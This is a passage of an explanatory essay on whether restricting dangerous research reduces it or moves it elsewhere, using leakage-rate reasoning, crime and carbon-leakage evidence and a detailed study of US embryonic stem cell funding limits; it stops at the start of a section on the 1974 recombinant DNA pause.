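# Does Restricting Dangerous Research Reduce It or Move It Elsewhere?

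## What displacement means and how it is measured

Governments, research funders and scientists sometimes restrict research they think is dangerous by outlawing it, refusing to fund it, blocking exports of the tools it needs, or agreeing among themselves to stop. Since the 1970s they have tried this with gene splicing, work with human embryos, experiments on viruses, strong cryptography and, most recently, the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Critics often argue that the work will continue in another country, with another funder's money, or in secret. This is called displacement, and the case for a restriction depends a good deal on how much of it to expect.

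Virologists and their governments are now having this argument over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In July 2026 the US government banned federal support for the kinds it considers dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, presents the ban as protection for American lives in its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. When the ban was still a proposal, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) objected in *Dual use and gain-of-function research* that controls at home cannot bind other nations and may give rivals an opportunity. They would rather let the research continue under much stricter safety rules.

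The same dispute arises in AI policy. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, 2026). Soon afterwards Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which firms pick the jurisdiction with the lightest rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this warning and disputes it, calling the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth.

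OpenAI predicts that work will move, which is displacement. Johnson predicts that a rival who never stopped will get ahead, which is a different concern because it could happen without a single project leaving the United States. A government may care about both.

### What can happen to restricted work

Displacement is restricted activity that moves to another place, funder or label, or into secrecy, because of the restriction. Work that foreign laboratories would have done anyway does not count. Forms of displacement include relocation, relabelling and concealment, which are defined below. The right-hand column shows what someone who knew only the published literature would find.

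| Outcome | What happens | What the literature would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | The work stops and nobody takes it up elsewhere | Fewer papers |
| Delay | The work stops for a time, then resumes | A dip, then a recovery |
| Relocation | The work moves to another country, state or institution | Fewer papers at home, more elsewhere |
| Relabelling | The same work continues under a description that the rule does not cover | Fewer papers under the old name, more under a new one |
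| Substitution | Researchers reach the same goal by a method or product that the rule does not cover | Fewer papers on the old method, more on the new |
| Concealment | The work continues in secret | Fewer papers |
| Spread of restraint | People outside the rule's reach cut back too, or copy the rule | Fewer papers at home and elsewhere |

Real reduction and concealment have the same entry, which is a large part of the difficulty.

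Displacement also includes a change of funder. Many research restrictions are funding conditions, which, unlike laws, bind only those who take a particular funder's money. A laboratory under such a condition can sometimes continue the research in the same building by finding a private donor.

Whether substitution counts as a failure depends on the restriction's purpose. Giordano and DiEuliis want scientists to check, before any risky experiment, whether a less harmful microbe or a computer model could answer the same question. A restriction that leads scientists to use such alternatives has worked. But when the goal itself is dangerous, such as making a weapon, the restriction fails if people can reach that goal another way.

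Some terms in the literature do not separate relocation from real reduction. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, mentions "regulatory flight", meaning that organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. An organisation that makes that choice may build the system elsewhere, which is relocation, or not build it at all, which is a real reduction. A count of such decisions would not show how many were of each kind.

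### The leakage rate and total risk

Climate economists have faced this problem for decades. A country that taxes carbon may see its steelworks close and foreign steelworks expand. IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for research:

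**L = increase elsewhere that the restriction causes ÷ decrease it causes where it applies**

**Net reduction = (1 − L) × decrease where it applies**

L ranges from 0, when nothing leaked, to 1, when every unit lost at home has reappeared elsewhere. For example, in *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020), a model of a Danish carbon tax has a leakage rate of around 70%, so global emissions fall by only about 30% of the Danish cut.

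L can also fall outside that range. A value above 1 means the restriction increases the activity it was meant to reduce. Some climate models produce such values, though the IPCC judged them unlikely under real-world conditions. A negative value means restraint has spread, and activity also declines where the rule does not apply. US officials hope for something like this from their 2026 ban. CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services encouraged "our international partners to join us".

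Estimates of L also depend on when they are made. A laboratory may close in a month, while its replacement abroad takes years to staff and equip, so an early estimate would be too low. If the home laboratory later reopens, some of the reduction measured early was only a delay.

So far this measure counts only activity, but the usual reason for restricting research is its danger. Suppose each unit of work elsewhere is *k* times as dangerous as a unit at home. If the restriction stops *N* units at home, it removes *N* units of risk there and adds *L* × *k* × *N* elsewhere. Total risk rises whenever *L* × *k* is greater than 1.

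If a rule stops 40 risky experiments a year in one country and 10 of them reappear abroad, L is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, and the world has 30 fewer experiments a year. If each experiment at home carries one unit of risk, the rule removes 40 units there. When k is 2, the ten foreign experiments add 20 units, so total risk falls by 20. When k is 5, they add 50, so total risk *rises* by 10 even though there are 30 fewer experiments. The break-even value of k is 4, which is 1 ÷ L. A rule with very little leakage can therefore reduce total risk even when conditions elsewhere are quite dangerous, but if half the stopped experiments move abroad, the rule increases total risk once conditions there are more than twice as dangerous as at home.

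For research, the value of k is mostly a matter of argument. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, raised the problem of gain-of-function work in countries with less stringent safety rules than the United States. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a broader claim about AI regulation, that risk moves from visible to opaque actors and that harm can grow there "with greater intensity and less accountability". Both give reasons to suspect that k is above 1, but neither measures it. Measuring k would require something like accident rates from laboratories both where the work was restricted and where it moved. The value could also be below 1 if the work moved to a better-run laboratory.

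The people who design a rule have some influence over both L and k. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), on restricting access to AI models, argues that if a restriction comes with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computing, more of the activity stays where auditors can see it. This should lower L. Some users would still leave, particularly those who want to avoid oversight, and k may rise because they are not a fair sample of everyone the rule affected. The simple formula doesn't show this effect because it uses a single average k.

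### Why it is hard to measure

Both halves of L compare what happened with what would have happened without the restriction. Nobody observes that counterfactual, so it is easy to mistake foreign research for displaced research. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. Two years later, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2016) warned that the longer the pause lasted, the likelier it was that the work would "simply move overseas". It added that such work was already going on abroad, and cited several papers. But those papers date from 2013 and 2014, and the experiments they report were under way before the pause. They support the narrower point that a US pause does not stop foreign laboratories, but they are not evidence that any work moved.

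Secret work is even harder to measure because it produces no papers. Suppose that 40 experiments disappear from the journals and 10 of them continue in secret. Someone counting publications would find a fall of 40 and no rise anywhere, and would estimate L at zero. The Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme shows that secret research can happen on a large scale. An estimate of L from public records is therefore closer to a lower limit wherever people have a motive to hide their work.

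When a country restricts a field and its share of the world's papers falls, people often conclude that the work went abroad, but the fall in share doesn't show this. Shares always add up to 100%, so if one country's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise, even if they publish no more than before. If the home country and the rest of the world each produce 100 papers a year, a drop in the home country's share from 50% to 37.5% after a restriction could mean 60 papers at home and still 100 elsewhere. In that case, 40 papers disappeared and L is 0. The same drop could also mean 75 papers at home and 125 elsewhere, in which case 25 papers moved and L is 1. Telling total success from total failure therefore requires absolute numbers and a counterfactual to compare them with.

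Economists often estimate what would have happened without a restriction using a method called difference-in-differences, which they have also applied to US limits on embryonic stem cell funding. They find a similar group that the restriction did not affect, and use its change over the same period as a guess at how the restricted group would have changed. Suppose that research output falls from 100 papers to 90 in the restricted country, while it grows from 100 to 130 in a similar unrestricted country. Had the restricted country grown at the same rate, it would have reached 130 papers, so the estimated effect of the restriction is a loss of 40 papers rather than 10.

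This assumes that the two would have moved in parallel without the restriction. Researchers can check whether they did so before it took effect, which helps but can't prove that they would have continued to.

If some of the work moves to the comparison country, the restriction changes that country's output too. If 10 of the neighbour's 130 papers came from projects that moved there, both countries would have reached 120 without the restriction. The true loss at home is then 30 and the gain next door is 10, which makes L about 0.33. The simple method still gives a loss of 40 because it counts the moved papers twice, once as a loss and once as growth that the restricted country missed. If restraint spreads and the neighbour cuts back too, the estimated effect is too small. A good study of displacement needs a comparison group that the work is unlikely to move to, or a separate estimate of what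 happened in the places where it might have gone.

### Base rates from crime and carbon

Criminologists have measured displacement more often than most researchers. When police or shopkeepers make a crime harder to commit in one place, for example with better locks or lighting, sceptics say that offenders will just commit it nearby instead. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures and found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations drawn from them. It found the opposite in 27%, a drop in crime beyond the measure's target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime at the target.

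The 26% measures how often reviewers saw signs of displacement. It doesn't measure how much crime moved, so it isn't a leakage rate of 0.26. The evidence is also rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each case contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the underlying studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and most gave no way to compare displacement with the gains. Still, the review is decent evidence that displacement is not automatic.

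Carbon researchers do estimate L itself. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and firms trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, the leakage rate ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The review also covers studies of what firms actually did. Three studies of international trade, when pooled, showed no statistically significant effect, but four studies of investment showed firms shifting new investment towards places without such a scheme.

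The lack of trade leakage may be partly due to the generous free permits that the European Union gave its vulnerable industries in the years that most of these studies cover. Leakage also does not seem to require a high carbon price. In China's pilot schemes, where the price averaged about $5 a tonne, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, firms cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well.

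Coverage matters more. In the models, extending the scheme to another 10% of the world's emissions lowers the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. Which countries join can matter as much as how many do. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through industrial competition drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

An OECD working paper from December 2025, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage from trade data for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median rate was about 3% and the mean 14%, because most cases leak little and a few, including small open economies and basic metals, leak a lot. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single case unless one knows which kind it is.

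Research may behave differently from these other cases. A steel buyer can change supplier fairly quickly, while a laboratory depends on trained people, equipment and permits, all of which are slow to move, so L should be low at first. The investment findings suggest that later displacement may show up more in where new laboratories open than in what existing ones publish. Motives also differ, since many thefts are opportunistic and a thief may well give up when he meets a good lock, but a government that wants a weapon has reason to persist. There is also much less evidence on research than the criminologists' 102 evaluations, because serious attempts to restrict a field are few, and no two of them are much alike.

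The most fundamental difference is that research produces knowledge, which others can copy. The risk of a laboratory accident grows roughly with the number of experiments, so L and k suit it well. They suit the risk of misuse less well, because one published result from anywhere may be enough. In the worked example the world ended up with 30 fewer experiments, but if one of the ten that went abroad yields a dangerous recipe and it is published, that reduction gives little protection against misuse. Unless everyone able to do such research holds back, restricting it mainly delays the dangerous result, and the length of the delay is a better measure of the restriction's effect than the leakage rate.

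## US limits on embryonic stem cell funding, 2001–2009

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to study early development and, eventually, to replace damaged tissue. Opponents objected because extracting the cells destroys the embryo, not because they feared an accident or a weapon. Scientists therefore had little reason to hide their work. Displacement should be easier to find in their published papers than in work on dangerous pathogens.

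### What the policy changed

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from the biotechnology company Geron. The work could not receive a federal grant because the Dickey-Wicker amendment bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has attached the amendment to the NIH's budget every year since the mid-1990s. Lawyers in the Clinton administration argued that a stem cell is not an embryo, so the government could pay for research on the cells as long as someone else paid to extract them. The NIH published guidelines on that basis in August 2000 and invited proposals, which the Bush administration then put on hold.

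*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes the compromise that Bush announced on 9 August 2001. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines, each a population of cells from one embryo that keeps dividing in the laboratory. They could not use it to derive new lines or to study lines derived after that date. These limits did not apply to private, state or local money. *International Stem Cell Collaboration* (Luo, Flynn and colleagues, 2011) reports that 21 lines were eligible.

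Bush's policy increased federal support for embryonic stem cell research, so whether it was a restriction depends on the comparison. Before 2001 the federal government had made no grants for this research, and by 2005 it was spending about $24 million a year on it. But the policy offered less than scientists had come to expect under Clinton's guidelines. Furman and colleagues measure it against those expectations, as most scientists did at the time.

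The policy also changed funding for deriving new lines less than its wording implies. The Dickey-Wicker amendment already barred the NIH from paying for derivation under Clinton's guidelines, and it still does. Bush withheld federal money for research using new lines, which gave scientists less reason to make them.

Anyone who wanted to use both federal money and newer lines had to keep the two in physically and organisationally separate laboratories. It was legal to use other funding for the newer lines, but doing so could mean buying a second set of equipment.

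How much displacement matters here depends on the policy's aim. A laboratory that switched to private money was complying with the policy if the aim was to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, but was defeating it if the aim was to reduce the number of embryos destroyed.

### The American shortfall

Furman and colleagues took 16 influential papers on human embryonic stem cells from a report that the NIH prepared in June 2001. They counted every later paper that cited one of the 16 as research that built on it, and sorted these papers by the corresponding author's country. For comparison, they used RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. This field also began in the United States in 1998, seemed about as important at the time, and faced no special restriction. Its techniques differ so much from those of stem cell research that scientists could not easily switch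 between the two fields.

They then applied difference-in-differences twice. They measured how US stem cell research changed relative to foreign stem cell research, and compared that with the same relative change in RNA interference research. This should cancel out any general shift of biology research away from the United States.

The study's headline result is a US shortfall of 35–40%. In the main model, US output in 2002–2007 averaged 41% below the level the comparison predicted, and most of the loss came early. Output was at 49% of the predicted level in 2001, 43% in 2002 and 40% in 2003. Much of the loss was a delay, since output then rose to 67% in 2004 and 79% in 2007, by which time the gap was no longer statistically significant.

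The recovery was uneven. The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 top-ranked research universities and 46% at other US institutions, and the top-ranked universities made up nearly all of theirs after 2003. These universities could raise money elsewhere. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004, had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work in separate laboratories. Foreign partners also helped. Papers with both US and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001, while papers by purely American teams fell much further behind. State governments had paid out almost nothing by the time the recovery began, so donors and foreign colleagues more likely started it.

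The policy probably doesn't explain the whole slump, because US output was already at half the predicted level in 2001. Bush announced the policy that August, and a project takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, but many of the papers published in 2001 must have come from projects that began before the result was known. US output was also only an estimated 64% of the predicted level in 1999, when the outlook for funding was improving. That estimate is based on few papers and is very imprecise, but it suggests that some of the measured gap may have had nothing to do with Bush.

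Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with other control groups. Compared with papers published alongside the 16 in the same journals, the US shortfall was 46% in 2002–2003 and 22% in 2004–2007. Compared with stem cell research that used adult or animal cells, it was 36% in 2002–2003 and then disappeared. They distrust this last comparison because scientists could readily substitute adult or animal cells for embryonic ones. But if many Americans had done so, US output in the comparison field would have risen and the shortfall would have looked larger, whereas it looked smaller. Perhaps the dispute over embryos also discouraged related kinds of stem cell research. Alternatively, Americans may have done unusually well in RNA interference, in which case the main estimate is too high.

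These results don't yet give a leakage rate, because the 41% describes the United States relative to all other countries. If the United States and the other countries combined would otherwise have produced equal numbers of papers, the same gap could mean a 41% fall at home with no change abroad, or a 26% fall at home and a 26% rise abroad. Furman and colleagues also compared the growth of foreign stem cell research with that of foreign research on RNA interference. Foreign stem cell research was about 8% above the expected level in 2002–2007, but the standard error implies a range from a fall of about 44% to a doubling. Both a 26% rise and no change are well within that range.

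### Studies that found no lasting loss

Other early studies reached similar conclusions. In 2006 Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick reported, based on a keyword search for papers, that the US share of embryonic stem cell research had been falling since 2001. In 2008 Aaron Levine compared citations of Thomson's 1998 paper with citations of a founding paper on RNA interference, and concluded that the United States was underperforming. Furman and colleagues note that his comparison was a simpler form of the one they later made.

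Researchers who counted papers on the cells themselves came to a different view. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan et al., 2015) identified 1,847 such papers and compared the US share of these papers with the US share of papers in two fields that the policy did not target. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) used a smaller set that ended in 2008. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold et al., 2012) used papers that had been checked by hand and included only those that reported experiments with the cells.

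| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing 16 core papers, to 2007 | RNA interference | 41% below the predicted level in 2002–2007, with most of the loss by 2003 |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers, 1999–2010 | Other stem cell research; RNA interference | A 34% share, against 31% and 34% in the comparison fields |
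| Moon and Cho | 993 papers, 1998–2008 | RNA interference | Share rose from 22% to 31%, while it fell from 47% to 34% in RNA interference |
| Löser and colleagues | 2,165 experimental papers, 2002–2011 | None | Share steady, at 41.2% in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011 |

The findings probably differ mainly because the field was tiny when the slump occurred. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's breakthrough, about 2% of their total. Even if American scientists had published nothing in those years, the US share for the whole twelve-year period would hardly have changed, so a slump of two or three years is compatible with a normal share overall. Vakili and colleagues also describe an early lag in US research behind the more permissive countries.

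The studies also counted different things. Furman and colleagues found 1,604 papers by US-based authors that cited the core papers from 2002 onwards. Löser and colleagues found only 185 US papers that reported experiments with human embryonic stem cells in 2002–2006. Even though the first count covers an extra year, most of the citing papers cannot have reported such experiments. They reflect the discovery's wider influence on American biology, and that influence may have suffered more than the experiments did. Löser and colleagues credit the United States with 14 of the world's 31 experimental papers (45%) in 2003, the year in which Furman and colleagues found the widest gap. With so few papers, a few more or fewer would change the US share noticeably.

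Furman and colleagues point out another weakness of citation counts. If scientists stopped citing the core papers to avoid the attention of funders, the count would fall even though the research continued, which would be a form of relabelling. They offer no evidence that this happened, but a count of papers that used the cells would be less affected by it.

Löser and colleagues also object to using RNA interference as the control field. It needs no rare material and only ordinary laboratory skills, whereas embryonic stem cells are hard to obtain and keep alive, so the two fields would have grown differently under any policy. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why the studies disagree, since Moon and Cho also used RNA interference and got the opposite result. The disagreement seems to depend more on what the researchers counted than on which field they used for comparison.

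A steady or normal US share doesn't prove that the policy had no effect, because American scientists had pioneered the field and might have been expected to hold an unusually large share of it. Löser and colleagues put the US share of research on induced pluripotent stem cells at 67% in 2008 and 49% in 2011. This related field began in 2007, and governments hardly restricted it. The comparable figure for embryonic stem cells in 2011 was 41%. By that standard, the US share of embryonic stem cell research may still have been somewhat low, although the US lead in the newer field was shrinking quickly.

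Overall, the evidence supports a real early delay that affected rather few papers, and gives little sign of a lasting loss.

### Deriving new cell lines

Total output could hide a decline in the creation of new stem cell lines, the activity Bush most wanted to discourage, so Moon and Cho divided the papers they studied by subject. The US share of papers on creating new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, then rebounded to 27.3% in 2006–2008. Over the first two periods, the US share of papers on turning the cells into other cell types rose from 25% to 31.6%. This appears to show that scientists avoided work the government would not fund and carried on with the rest.

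These percentages are based on very few papers. The United States had two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. Between the first two periods, its output more than doubled but its share nearly halved, because other countries went from six papers to 31. A joint paper is counted once for each country involved. If the United States had kept its 25% share of the 2002–2005 total, it would have had nine papers instead of five, so the whole effect is about four papers.

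Moon and Cho think that Americans kept deriving stem cell lines by working with foreign partners. Of the 37 US derivation papers in their data, 26 (70%) had a foreign co-author, compared with 41% of all US papers on embryonic stem cells and 23% of US papers on RNA interference. The partners also tended to work in countries with more permissive rules. But Americans who derived new lines were already collaborating abroad before Bush's policy gave them another reason to do so. Both US derivation papers from before the policy had foreign co-authors, and Thomson had long worked with colleagues in Israel.

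The policy's supporters objected to making new stem cell lines from embryos, and counting papers is a poor way to measure that. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 1,000 lines were publicly known by the end of 2009, though only 21 had been eligible for US federal money. Laboratories around the world had clearly gone on making them. Of the nearly 1,600 lines known by mid-2012, about 500 had never appeared in a scientific paper and another 650 had appeared in just one. Nobody knows how many lines there would have been without the US limit, so these figures do not show that it moved any of this work elsewhere.

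Fewer new lines might not mean fewer destroyed embryos, because scientists usually derive lines from embryos that fertility patients no longer need and that clinics would otherwise discard. The International Society for Stem Cell Research made this argument in 2026, when the NIH was considering new limits. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* quotes the society as saying that the limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed". The argument seems right for surplus embryos, but it would not hold for embryos that scientists create specially for research. It also does not address the objection of people who oppose the government's involvement regardless of how many embryos are destroyed.

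### State and private money

The clearest shift was from federal funding to private and state funding. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement, and several universities received pledges of more than $10 million each. State governments followed. In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 71, which committed the state to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years. Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007), in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research*, trace the states' leading role directly to the restrictions on federal money.

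US states provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the NIH spent about $88 million on it in the 2008 financial year. If the states would have spent nothing without the federal limit, then the leakage rate in dollars was below 1 only if the limit reduced NIH spending by more than $250 million a year. That would mean the NIH would otherwise have spent nearly four times as much as it did, which seems unlikely for the period. The limit may well have increased total American spending on the research it was meant to hold back, though some states would probably have paid for stem cell research anyway in the hope of attracting industry.

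State money arrived slowly, which fits the pattern of an early slump followed by recovery. New Jersey was the first state to award research funds, in December 2005, and even in 2007 scientists had received only a limited part of the approved money as grants. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005–2006 with two that began in 2007–2008 and with those that never did. Publication trends were similar in all three groups until about 2007. Output then rose steeply in the early-funding states and fell in the states without funding, while the late funders fell behind and then recovered. California ended up with 30% of US papers and Massachusetts with 12%.

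Some of this may have been relocation within the United States, but the comparison cannot show how much, because the states that paid mostly had strong universities and biotechnology firms. They had the most to gain and might have pulled ahead anyway. Other states restricted the research, though they generally had little of it already. Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose, and South Dakota, Kansas and Nebraska also passed restrictive laws.

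California's scientists made little use of their freedom to spend state money on stem cell lines that had been ineligible for federal funding under Bush. Schuldt and colleagues examined 185 embryonic stem cell studies, published in 2008–2011, that the state's new institute had helped fund. Of these, 171 (92%) used at least one of the old lines that had been eligible, and 143 used only those lines. Many of the studies also had NIH grants, which could explain the choice, but 50 of the 75 without NIH grants also used only the old lines.

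Schuldt and colleagues think that scientists chose the old lines mostly because other scientists had already used them. A laboratory that picks a familiar line can compare its results with earlier ones and knows how the cells behave. To test the idea, they built a simple model in which each new study uses two lines. Each line has a 15% chance of being new and is otherwise drawn from the existing lines with probability proportional to their past use. The model includes no policy, yet it produces a pattern much like the real one, in which one line from Thomson's laboratory appears in 996 of 2,338 studies. The real pattern was also similar in countries with very different laws.

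If Schuldt and colleagues are right, the limit on eligible lines changed less than scientists feared, and the United States recovered partly because the limit had done less damage. But they acknowledge that policy may still have mattered, even though their model works without it. For eight years, the federal rules made the old lines far easier for Americans to use than any others. When early popularity leads to more use, that advantage could last long after the rules end.

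### Countries with stricter rules

The US policy was only a funding condition, but some other countries restricted the research by law. Germany forbids scientists from deriving embryonic stem cell lines. They may import lines, but only those derived before a cut-off date, which a 2008 amendment moved from 1 January 2002 to 1 May 2007 (Luo and Matthews, *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, 2013).

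A cut-off date is meant to keep a ban from moving the destruction of embryos abroad. Without one, German demand for cells could lead a foreign laboratory to destroy more embryos. Cells that already exist when the rule is made cannot have been derived in response to it. The US policy also had a cut-off date. The protection weakens if a government later moves the date, as Germany did, because foreign laboratories may then expect it to move again.

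Vakili and colleagues sorted countries by how much law or culture constrained embryonic stem cell research. The ten constrained countries, which include Germany, Japan, France and Italy, produced 11% of the world's papers in that field, compared with 25% of papers on RNA interference and 27–28% of those on other stem cells, depending on the period. Germany produced 4% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 7% and 8% in the other two fields, and Japan produced 4%, compared with 10% and 9%. These gaps are far larger than any in the US figures. Rules that apply to everyone, or a culture hostile to the work, seem to reduce the research much more than the loss of one funder does.

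This comparison should be read with caution because it compares countries rather than measuring change. A country whose public and scientists dislike embryo research is likely both to restrict it and to do little of it, so its low output may reflect that dislike rather than the law. Vakili and colleagues also kept each country in one category for the whole period, although some relaxed their rules. Löser and colleagues found that Germany's output increased between 2007 and 2011 despite its strict law, while output in permissive Israel and Singapore barely changed.

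The change in the world total also can't be determined from these shares. If the constrained countries' 11% was about 200 of the 1,847 papers, the possibilities lie between two extremes. If no work moved, those countries would have needed about 550 papers to reach a 25% share, so the world lost about 350 papers. If all of it moved, they would otherwise have produced about 460 of the same 1,847 papers, and the world lost none. Permissive countries had an unusually large share of the field, at 54% compared with 37–43% in the other two fields, but that follows automatically from the constrained countries' low share.

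Evidence on whether other countries gained from the US limits is mixed. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine described the reluctance of the United States and others as an opportunity. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field. Yet Furman and colleagues note that few countries changed their policies radically at the time of Bush's decision or because of it, and that foreign funding remained small even compared with the limited US funding. Some of the alarm about foreign competition rested on fraud by the Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk, who drew wide attention from American scientists when he falsely announced that he had made stem cell lines matched to individual patients.

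### Whether scientists moved

Counts of papers show little about where scientists went, because those who emigrate, join a company or leave the field all disappear from the American academic literature. According to Moon and Cho, Levine thought that part of the US underperformance came from scientists moving into the private sector, where they have less reason to publish. Their research would have continued in the United States without appearing in the literature, so the fall in US papers would exaggerate the real reduction.

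Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell scientist in Bonn, told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that he thought every day about taking his work elsewhere, and that many German colleagues felt the same. He was still in Bonn at the time. Scientists who want to leave may not do so, particularly if they have a laboratory, staff and permits in one place.

One case suggests that unpredictable rules can drive researchers away as effectively as strict ones. *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, by Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, reports an interview with a junior researcher who had built her work on a stem cell line that Harvard had derived with private money. The line was ineligible for federal funding, so she used California's funds. When President Obama lifted Bush's limits in March 2009, she expected to be able to use federal grants. But in December the NIH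 restricted the line to research on type 1 diabetes because of the wording of the embryo donors' consent, and she studied the nervous system. She considered leaving the field, even though the new policy was supposed to expand it. A judge added to the uncertainty in August 2010 by briefly halting all federal funding for embryonic stem cell research.

Most scientists could find a foreign collaborator more easily than they could emigrate. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30% of US embryonic stem cell papers had a co-author abroad. American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Part of the difference arose because constrained countries had fewer embryonic stem cell scientists to work with.

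Luo and colleagues disagree that policy affected these partnerships. In stem cell papers from 2008, they found that 27% of those with a US author were international, close to the 30% for American science as a whole, and that the most frequent partner countries were mostly the usual ones. Luo and Matthews found that the main networks of 2000 were still dominant in 2010. But both studies cover all types of stem cell, and by Vakili and colleagues' figures, fewer than 3% of those papers are about embryonic cells. Even a large shift in embryonic research would barely change their results, so the studies do not contradict the finding about embryonic cells.

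A joint paper by American and foreign scientists is also ambiguous evidence that research moved abroad. The foreign scientists may have done the restricted step in their own country while the Americans did the rest, or the Americans may have done most of the work at home, using private money and a newer stem cell line from a foreign colleague. Vakili and colleagues credit the paper to the United States in both cases, so their US total may include some research that had partly moved abroad.

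### Induced pluripotent cells as a substitute

In 2007 scientists in Japan and the United States showed that they could turn adult human cells into cells much like embryonic ones. These induced pluripotent stem cells require no embryo, so the objection to embryonic research does not apply to them. Scientists can also make them from a patient's own cells to study that person's disease. If the funding limits hastened the discovery, they helped scientists reach the same goal without destroying embryos, which many supporters of the limits would have welcomed.

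Owen-Smith and colleagues suggest that research on induced pluripotent stem cells may have developed so quickly partly because scientists wanted to work free of restrictions. Some of the circumstances fit this explanation. Japan was among the constrained countries in Vakili's classification, and one of the first American teams to make the cells was Thomson's, which had worked amid the dispute over embryo research from the beginning. But the ability to match cells to patients would have been reason enough to pursue the method under any policy, and no study has compared the pace of discovery with a plausible estimate of what it would have been without the restrictions.

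Tighter limits might also have delayed the substitute, and a policy that stopped embryonic research completely might have prevented it. Owen-Smith and colleagues point out that the scientists who made induced cells relied on skills and protocols from embryonic stem cell research. They also needed embryonic cells to check their results against. Of the 512 papers on human induced cells that Löser and colleagues collected for 2007–2011, 392 also involved embryonic cells, and 218 of those used them only as a comparison. For its first few years, the substitute therefore gave scientists a new use for embryonic cells.

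Scientists replaced embryonic cells with induced cells on a large scale later, after Obama had lifted the limits. NIH (2026) reported that its support for embryonic stem cell research had been roughly flat since 2019 while its support for induced cells kept rising, and that it had approved its last new embryonic line in December 2023. By then scientists had 503 approved lines to choose from. In January 2026 the agency paused the approval of new lines, citing falling demand, and asked scientists which kinds of research still needed embryonic cells. Induced cells had become more attractive for many purposes while federal money was available for both.

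## Scientists' own moratoria: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Many stem cell scientists opposed Bush's limits, so it is hardly surprising that they looked for money elsewhere. One might expect less displacement when the scientists who would have to move the work are the ones asking for it to stop. Biologists asked for this in 1974, over some kinds of gene splicing, and again in December 2024, over bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. (Flu researchers also paused some of their work in 2012, two years before the US government began a pause of its own.)

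### The 1974 pause

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Some worried about what the bacteria might do if they escaped. The usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might conceivably spread cancer.

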